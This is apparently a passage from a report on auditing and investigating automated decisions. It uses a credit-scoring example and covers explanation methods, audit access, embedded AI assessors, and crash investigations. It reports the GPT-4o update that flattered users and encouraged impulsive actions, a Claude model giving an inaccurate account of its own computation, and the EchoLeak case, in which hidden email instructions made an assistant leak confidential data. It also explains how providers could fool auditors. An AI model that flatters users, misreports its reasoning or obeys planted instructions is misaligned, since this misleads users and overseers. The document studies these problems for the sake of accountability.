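Some providers might go beyond choosing a convenient method and deliberately manipulate the explanations. Bordt and colleagues cite research that did this with LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. This is possible partly because many methods query the model about made-up people, and when there are hundreds of inputs, most of these people look unlike any real applicant. A lender could therefore add code that recognises unrealistic applicants and ignores their postcodes. Real applicants would still lose 10 points, but the explanation would show the postcode as hardly mattering, because it would be based mostly on made-up applicants.

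An examiner who reads the code might find a trick like this. Objecting to a lender's choice of model or settings is much harder, since the lender can usually say that the choice performed well on its own data.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who has no access to the model. The auditor receives a random set of cases, with the decision and local explanation for each, and checks whether they are consistent with one another. Applicants who pool their refusal letters would be in much the same position.

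In this framework, a local explanation is a region around a person and a simple rule for everyone in that region. For example, the lender might tell the refused applicant that it refuses everyone with an income of 40 or less and a debt of 8 or more. This rule is false, because someone with the same income and debt but an unlisted postcode scores 24 and gets the loan. The auditor can find the mistake by looking for approved applicants inside the region. The local loss is the proportion of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer.

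Finding enough people in the region can be hard. If 5% of applicants have the incomes and debts the rule describes, a random sample of 1,000 files will include about 50 of them. But if the model has hundreds of inputs and the rule covers one applicant in a million, the auditor will probably find nobody in the region except the applicant who received the explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of files needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region. In one of their examples, the regions have to be tiny. The data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation with a straight boundary either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of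 inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one billionth of the data.

This example is artificial, and credit data may be easier to explain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors, a method that looks for large regions where the decision stays the same, can be checked on tables with few inputs. Their proof does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP value does not belong to any definite region. It also assumes the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who can invent applicants could put all of them inside the region.

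Still, the result is discouraging for consumer groups that hope to expose a lender by collecting letters. Passing the test would not prove much either, because an explanation can match nearby decisions and mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model to check explanations in complex settings.

### How honest explanations can shorten an audit

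Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far in calling explanations useless to anyone who can query the model. In the *XAudit* setup, the auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, meaning that changing this input alone can change the decision. Both sides agree on an explanation method before the audit. The auditor then submits invented cases, and the company returns a decision and an explanation for each.

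The number of queries falls most for linear models such as the lender's formula. If the company always returns the nearest counterfactual, one query is enough, because the shortest path to the decision boundary changes each input in proportion to its weight.

Suppose the lender keeps the refused applicant's postcode fixed and returns the nearest counterfactual for income and debt. The nearest approved applicant has an income of 41.2 and a debt of 5.6:

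41.2 − 2 × 5.6 − 10 = 20

The counterfactual raises income by 1.2 and lowers debt by 2.4. Debt changes twice as much, so the auditor can conclude, without seeing the formula, that debt weighs twice as much as income. If the model ignored debt, the counterfactual would have left it at 8.

But the lender held the postcode fixed, so this counterfactual doesn't show whether the postcode affected the decision. The proof assumes that every input can take any value, whereas a postcode is either on the list or not. The auditor would still have to submit the same application twice, once with a listed postcode and once with an unlisted one.

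For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision. If the input under suspicion isn't on the path, the auditor changes another input to reach a different branch. Yadav and colleagues compared this strategy with random testing, running each 1,000 times on every tree. These are some of the averages:

| Data | Input under suspicion | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
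|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors helped less reliably. In the worst case, they gave the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, but with typical anchors, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries as without them to learn a linear model of the income data. How many queries an explanation saves depends on the model and the explanation method. None of these experiments included a large neural network.

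Agreeing on a method in advance also removes some of the provider's freedom. For example, a regulator could require every lender to use SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group. But a lender could still choose a model whose explanations look harmless.

The savings depend on the lender's honesty. If the lender returned an income of 46 thousand euros and an unchanged debt of 8 thousand as the nearest counterfactual, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores debt. The model would approve an applicant with these figures, but they require a change of 6 thousand euros in income, and a nearer counterfactual exists.

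Yadav and colleagues suggest ways to check for such lies. To check a counterfactual, the auditor can test random points closer to the applicant and see whether any would get the loan. To check an anchor, the auditor can test random points inside its region. By their formula, 738 test cases are enough to estimate how often the anchor holds, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Random testing without explanations needs only 59 pairs of cases (118 queries) for a 95% chance of catching an input that changes the decision in 5% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors if the company is likely to lie, which is close to Bordt and colleagues' advice.

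An auditor who distrusts the lender can still use some of its explanations. If the lender admits that it refused somebody a loan because of their postcode, two queries are enough to confirm it. If the lender attributes none of a decision to the postcode, the auditor has to search for a counterexample and may never be sure that none exists. Incriminating explanations are therefore good leads, but reassuring ones deserve little weight until tested.

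The lender could also answer all the queries with a harmless model instead of the one it really uses. Yadav and colleagues see no way for an auditor to detect this from the answers alone, and direct testing of decisions has the same weakness. Comparing the answers with letters that real applicants received would help, but the lender could use the real model for past applicants and the harmless one for invented ones. One solution is for a trusted third party to hold the real model and answer the queries. Auditors could also inspect the system that the lender uses.

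### What each kind of access lets an auditor verify

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do with different levels of access. They use "outside-the-box access" for information about how a company built and uses a system, including its training data and internal documents. Applied to the lender, the levels look like this:

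| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Decisions on chosen test cases | Whether a change of postcode alone changes a decision, and how often |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal computations | That the formula deducts 10 points, and that it has no other hidden conditions |
| Training data | The records from which the model learned | Whether past defaults support the deduction, and whether some groups are missing from the records |
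| Internal documents | Design records, code and the results of internal tests | Who chose the postcodes and why, whether the lender knew about the gap, and what it did about it |

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists but cannot rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. The result also depends on which cases the auditor thinks to try. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot examine a system's parts separately. If a filter rejects certain postcodes before the model calculates a score, tests of the whole system will reveal the rejections but not their source.

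Despite these limits, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, which provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access.

With white-box access, auditors can use the model's mathematics to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also describe checking whether a neural network's internal values encode a characteristic. If a second model can't predict an applicant's ethnic group from these values, that is better evidence of equal treatment than a few hundred matching decisions. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting networks are imperfect. The lender's formula is easy to read, but an auditor with full access to a model with a million parameters may still understand very little of it.

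Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that auditors' access should match the question under audit and take account of privacy, security and intellectual property. Auditors may also need access at several companies. If a lender bought its model, the seller may have the training data while the lender has the records of decisions.

Companies often object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose several precautions:

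- Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never lets them copy the parameters.
- They could develop their tests on a mock model, and the company could then run the tests on the real one.
- They could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.
- Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

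With such measures, auditors may be no more likely to leak secrets than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. Even the EU's AI Act lets authorities demand source code only as a last resort. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, because a finding of no discrimination means little if the reader doesn't know what they could examine.

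### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two developers of large language models began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such assessors should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled system for funding them.

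On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their findings. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

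OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) as assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The agreements differ in length and scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. The access rules limit what the team can see, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour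 such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

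Evaluators who work inside a company can find problems that tests of a finished product would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Others depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An outsider who can only query the final version would have to rely on the company's account of its internal use and procedures.

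The right to redact brings back part of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe. The assessors may see the evidence, but other people read only what the company leaves in, and the company has an interest in what they read. This is already a practical concern. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers usually can't tell whether a redaction protects a legitimate secret or saves the company from embarrassment. Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its work could help, especially if it can describe what kind of evidence is missing.

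### Readable models and tests of outcomes

Regulators could avoid many of these problems by requiring models that people can read directly. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is the only solution if society doesn't want to give the company any discretion, though it might slow innovation. They expect explanations of such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposed interests.

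The lender's formula only partly supports their expectation. It is as readable as a model can be, but the lender could still produce a SHAP chart in which the postcode has no share. Readability protects only people who have access to the model, so the chart might mislead an applicant who doesn't have the formula but would not mislead an auditor who does.

The auditor must also confirm that the lender uses this formula. If the auditor recalculates the scores of 598 random applicants and all of them match the lender's records, the formula is probably right for at least 199 applicants in 200. This check is much easier than verifying an explanation of a complex model, because each score has only one correct value.

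Tests of outcomes, such as comparing approval rates between groups, work for any model and don't depend on the lender's explanations. Decisions that applicants have already received are also difficult to fake. But the lender could pass this test by keeping the postcode deduction and giving extra points to other members of group B until the approval rates were equal. Some people would still lose a loan because of where they live.

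An auditor of a credit model with few inputs would probably get more reliable evidence from a readable formula and tests of outcomes than from any number of SHAP charts. Large language models have no such formula, so their auditors depend more on extensive testing and on access to the company.

However, auditors can't completely ignore a lender's explanations, because the law requires lenders to give them to applicants. An auditor may have to check whether the letters sent to applicants give the real reasons. The auditor could start with the 75 people in the sample who lost a loan only because of the deduction, and count how many of their letters mention the postcode.

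## Finding out why a system failed

A failure investigation starts from a known harm, such as a death or a wrongly refused loan, and works backwards to its causes, whereas a compliance check starts from a rule. An auditor who draws 598 random decisions can estimate how often the lender's model goes wrong. An investigator usually has a single case that wasn't chosen at random, which is poor evidence of how often failures happen. A system can also meet every requirement and still cause harm in a situation that no requirement covers.

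Investigators try to separate the trigger of a failure from the conditions that let it cause harm. Suppose a clerk types a debt of 12 instead of 8 for an applicant with an income of 40 and an unlisted postcode. The applicant scores 16 instead of 24, and the lender refuses the loan. The typing error is the trigger, and the conditions might include a form that accepts any number and the lender's failure to check entries against applicants' documents. Correcting the entry helps only this applicant, so protecting later applicants requires changing the conditions.

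*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as a search for technical, organisational and contextual factors, and describes its use in AI safety as still at an early stage. Transport investigators have much more experience with it, so some of the best-documented AI failures involve self-driving cars.

### The steps of an investigation

1. Secure the records before anyone overwrites them. This includes a copy of the exact model, which the company may replace within days.
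2. Build a timeline, preferably from sources that different parties control, such as a vehicle's log, a bystander's video and phone records.
3. Recover what the system detected and computed. A camera image of a pedestrian doesn't prove that the software recognised one.
4. Replay the event with one factor changed. If the harm disappears, that factor contributed to it.
5. Trace each factor to the system's design, its data, its operation or the people who supervised it.
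6. Recommend a remedy, and check later whether it worked.

The fourth step can mislead an investigator when there are several faults. Suppose the applicant with the mistyped debt also lives in a listed postcode. The score is 40 − 24 − 10 = 6. Correcting the debt raises it to 14, and removing the postcode deduction raises it to 16, so neither change alone is enough for approval. Someone who tested only one factor at a time might conclude that neither caused the rejection, although correcting both would raise the score to 24.

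### What someone must have recorded beforehand

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and payment services. Most of the list applies to other AI systems too:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information reached the system | Radar readings, or a web page that an agent opened |
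| Model version and change log | Which model ran, and what had changed recently | The software release on a car |
| Settings | The thresholds, standing instructions and random numbers in use | The lender's threshold of 20 |
| Intermediate outputs | How the system interpreted its inputs | "Bicycle, not in the car's path" |
| Tool calls | What an agent did outside the model, and what came back | A payment request and the resulting error code |
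| Human actions | What users, operators and remote staff saw and did | A remote assistant's answer to a question from a car |

Without the system's version and settings, investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. They may also need to know the state of the outside world, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after an agent used it.

In 2017 Alan Winfield, who also worked on IEEE 7001, and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the system's internal state. IEEE 7001's levels for accident investigators require similar logs. For a language model agent, the recorder would be a dated log of prompts, outputs, tool calls and model versions.

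Investigators can recover a flight recorder from an aircraft's wreckage, but an AI agent's log usually sits on a company's servers and may contain private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where incidents would be more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. In 2025, Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some approved business customers it stored nothing by default. Investigators might therefore have no log to examine if a harm came to light after six weeks.

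A company could also alter a log after an accident. One safeguard would be to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with a regulator, because any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal events that the company never logged.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

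The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This may make companies more willing to cooperate. Uber supplied the data from its driving system, and investigators checked the vehicle's movements against separate recordings from Volvo's own control modules. The data show how the software interpreted the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
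|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's path |
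| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a classification lasted long enough, the software assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and its design did not account for jaywalking.

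The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of when it became too late to stop. The software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, and about 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have let the SUV stop in time.

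When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so by design it only sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

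The operator told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the vehicle showed her looking down for about a third of the time it was moving. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

Volvo then simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which in the real car switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. It tried 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and also avoided her. Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and Uber changed several features at once, so its simulation can't show which of them mattered.

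The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The simulations don't support singling out the operator, since better software or Volvo's brakes would probably also have prevented the death. The contributing factors matter more for prevention, because another operator might have been just as distracted. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 and could not document how often it checked the videos of its operators.

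By December 2018, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalking. It had also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in the vehicle. The NTSB also made recommendations to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The first, as quoted in NHTSA's reply of March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020), concerned new requirements for companies that test automated driving systems. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

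### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned two reports, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical cause and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined them into one timeline:

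- 0.78 seconds before impact, the pedestrian enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The car does not brake.
- 0.3 seconds before impact, the software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time.
- The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its collision detector wrongly registers a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds after impact, the car stops. It starts moving again 0.05 seconds later.
- At 5.8 seconds, the software reacts to a slipping wheel, and the car begins to slow down.
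- At 8.8 seconds, the car stops for good.

The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise acknowledged that a map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car's body blocked the laser sensors' view of the area close to it. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

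Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so checking each component against its specification might have found nothing wrong. Koopman attributes the crash partly to "functional insufficiencies", meaning the system did what its designers specified but the specification was inadequate.

Cruise's public summary described the first impact as unavoidable. But Koopman, citing Exponent's report, notes that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Quinn Emanuel pointed out that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true", but a driverless car must expect other drivers to make mistakes. The Nissan triggered the accident, but that does not explain why the driverless car moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

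The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) published in a filing to a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In most of those meetings, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly.

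NHTSA received a copy of the video that day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm relied mainly on documents and Cruise employees' memories, and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and to report annually on its compliance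 during the three-year agreement.

The records of what people saw were much poorer than the records of what the car did. A forensic review could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise's database recorded who had opened it but not who had looked at the photographs of the scene. Fortune (2024) reports that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw. Smith (2024) notes that the report contains nothing about internal discussions at GM, which was also a client of Quinn Emanuel.

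In November 2023, Cruise recalled its software to change how its cars behave after a collision, according to NHTSA. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and the school buses

A current investigation shows why someone has to check whether a remedy worked. On 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car operated by Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hit.

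The assistant's wrong answer looks like the trigger. To find the conditions behind the failure, investigators would need to know what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and why the car relied on the answer. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

Waymo had already tried to fix a related problem. According to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Its inquiry, which Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) announced in November,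 covers 2,895 vehicles.

### Failures of language models and agents

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. "Cognitive" here describes faults in behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

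The scheme has been applied to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The email was a contextual factor, and the surrounding software's failure to filter it was a system factor.

It is unclear why the model followed the hidden text. It may have mistaken the text for a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. The first problem might call for clearer labels on outside text, and the second for different training. Public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which happened. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and Microsoft's change logs. The model's written reasoning could also help, although it may not reflect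 how the model reached its output.

Public databases rarely fill this gap, because most rely on news articles and voluntary reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures, with their mechanisms labelled where the evidence allowed. In 336 of the records, an agent built on a generative model took an action, and 81 of those involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how they collected the records and does not measure the risk of using agents.

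### The overly flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), told users that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had found this account "relatively thin" and welcomed a fuller one three days later. That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), goes much further, but an investigator would still need the evidence behind it:

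| What OpenAI told the public | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| The training used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The weight of each reward signal before and after the update |
| Several changes looked good individually but may have caused the problem together | Models trained with different combinations of the changes |
| Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good | The test questions, the detailed results and a sample of conversations |
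| Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off | Their original comments, and a record of who read them |
| OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it | Minutes of the decision, including any objections |

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Confirming it would take more than changing one factor, because OpenAI named three changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Two of these are the old model and the released one, so a full comparison requires training six more models. OpenAI also made other changes, and each doubles the number of combinations. An outside investigator could not train these models without OpenAI's data and code.

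The supervision failures are easier to establish. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company overrode its testers' doubts because the quantitative results looked good. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let such doubts block a launch.

Someone who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to leave their job needs to know when the update was live and that the answer may have been too agreeable, but not how the reward signals were weighted. OpenAI admitted it had not announced the update in advance, so many users probably had no reason to suspect anything had changed.

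### Duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a credit model could qualify. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like the right to explanation, the duty will probably have little effect on credit models before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

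Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the need to stop the harm quickly. If the provider first saves a complete copy of the faulty version, it can withdraw the system without destroying the evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified as a critical safety incident.

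A report under SB 53 needs little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident counts as critical, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. That is enough to alert officials to a problem, but not enough for them to reconstruct the failure. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, so a report filed after 15 days can only be a starting point.

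### When the evidence belongs to someone else

Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may contain an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds it applied.

Suppose the lender buys software that reads applicants' bank statements by sending them to a third company's language model. The model misreads a debt of 8 as 12, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender has the statement and the wrong figure. The software company has the prompt and the code that extracted the figure from the model's output, and the model's developer knows which version was running. If the developer has since replaced that version, it may be impossible to reproduce the error, but the applicant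 can still demand an explanation from the lender.

In Tempe, the NTSB could draw on data from Uber, Volvo and, through the police, the phone's content providers. In Austin, the school district's buses had their own cameras. A refused applicant has no comparable access to evidence, and a small lender may not have much more.

The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply, to have written agreements with their component suppliers about information and technical access. But these agreements exist to help the provider comply, so a lender that only uses the system should negotiate its own. It could require its suppliers to record the version and settings behind every decision, announce updates, keep old versions long enough for complaints to arrive, and help with investigations. The lender has to agree on this before it refuses its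 first applicant, because a supplier may not otherwise keep the records and versions an investigation needs.

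## Explanations of language models: written reasoning and internal evidence

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each applicant's letter and bank statements, writes some reasoning, and ends with "approve" or "refuse". An auditor can no longer recalculate the score, and the methods that explained the formula work less well on the model.

### Open text and varying answers

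The formula had three inputs, so a SHAP calculation could add them in only six orders. If every word of a 300-word letter counts as an input, the number of possible orders has 615 digits. A computer can sample some of them, but the results would still be hard to interpret. Removing the word "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses its meaning, and there is no average letter to compare this one with. Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because it isn't obvious whether replacing one word is a smaller change than adding a sentence.

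A language model's answers can also vary, because it usually picks each word partly at random. It might refuse an application in the morning and approve an identical one in the afternoon. Two test applications were enough to show that the formula used the postcode, but if a language model gave them different answers, the difference could be due to chance.

The auditor therefore has to compare rates. Suppose the auditor submits the same letter 200 times with a listed postcode and 200 times with an unlisted one, and the model refuses 120 of the first group and 90 of the second. The refusal rates differ by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. With only 20 runs of each and the same refusal rates, the interval would be about −16 to 46, and the auditor could conclude very little. More runs reduce the uncertainty about this one letter, but the auditor needs to test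 other letters to find out how the model treats applicants in general.

Unlike the formula, the model can write an explanation of its own decision. The text is usually fluent and easy to understand, whether or not it describes what the model did.

### Asking the model afterwards

The easiest evidence for an auditor to collect is the answer a model gives when asked why it made a decision, but that answer comes with nothing to check it against.

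In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such answer with the model's internal computations. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

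When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They repeated the analysis on this conversation and found the same two pathways.

The school method gives 95, so someone who wants to check the sum can use the explanation. The explanation is less useful for predicting the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model whose rough estimate is too high could answer 105.

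Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data. If the lender's model was trained on thousands of refusal letters that mention debt, it could easily give debt as the reason for a refusal that depended more on the postcode.

Explanations after the fact are sometimes right. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and a headache, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and added that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its internal values represented preeclampsia before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested decreased appetite,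 which fits a different diagnosis.

The explanation was right about preeclampsia but wrong about the addition, and nobody could have told the difference from the text alone. An auditor can use such explanations to decide what to test, but shouldn't report them as findings.

### Written reasoning and the hint tests

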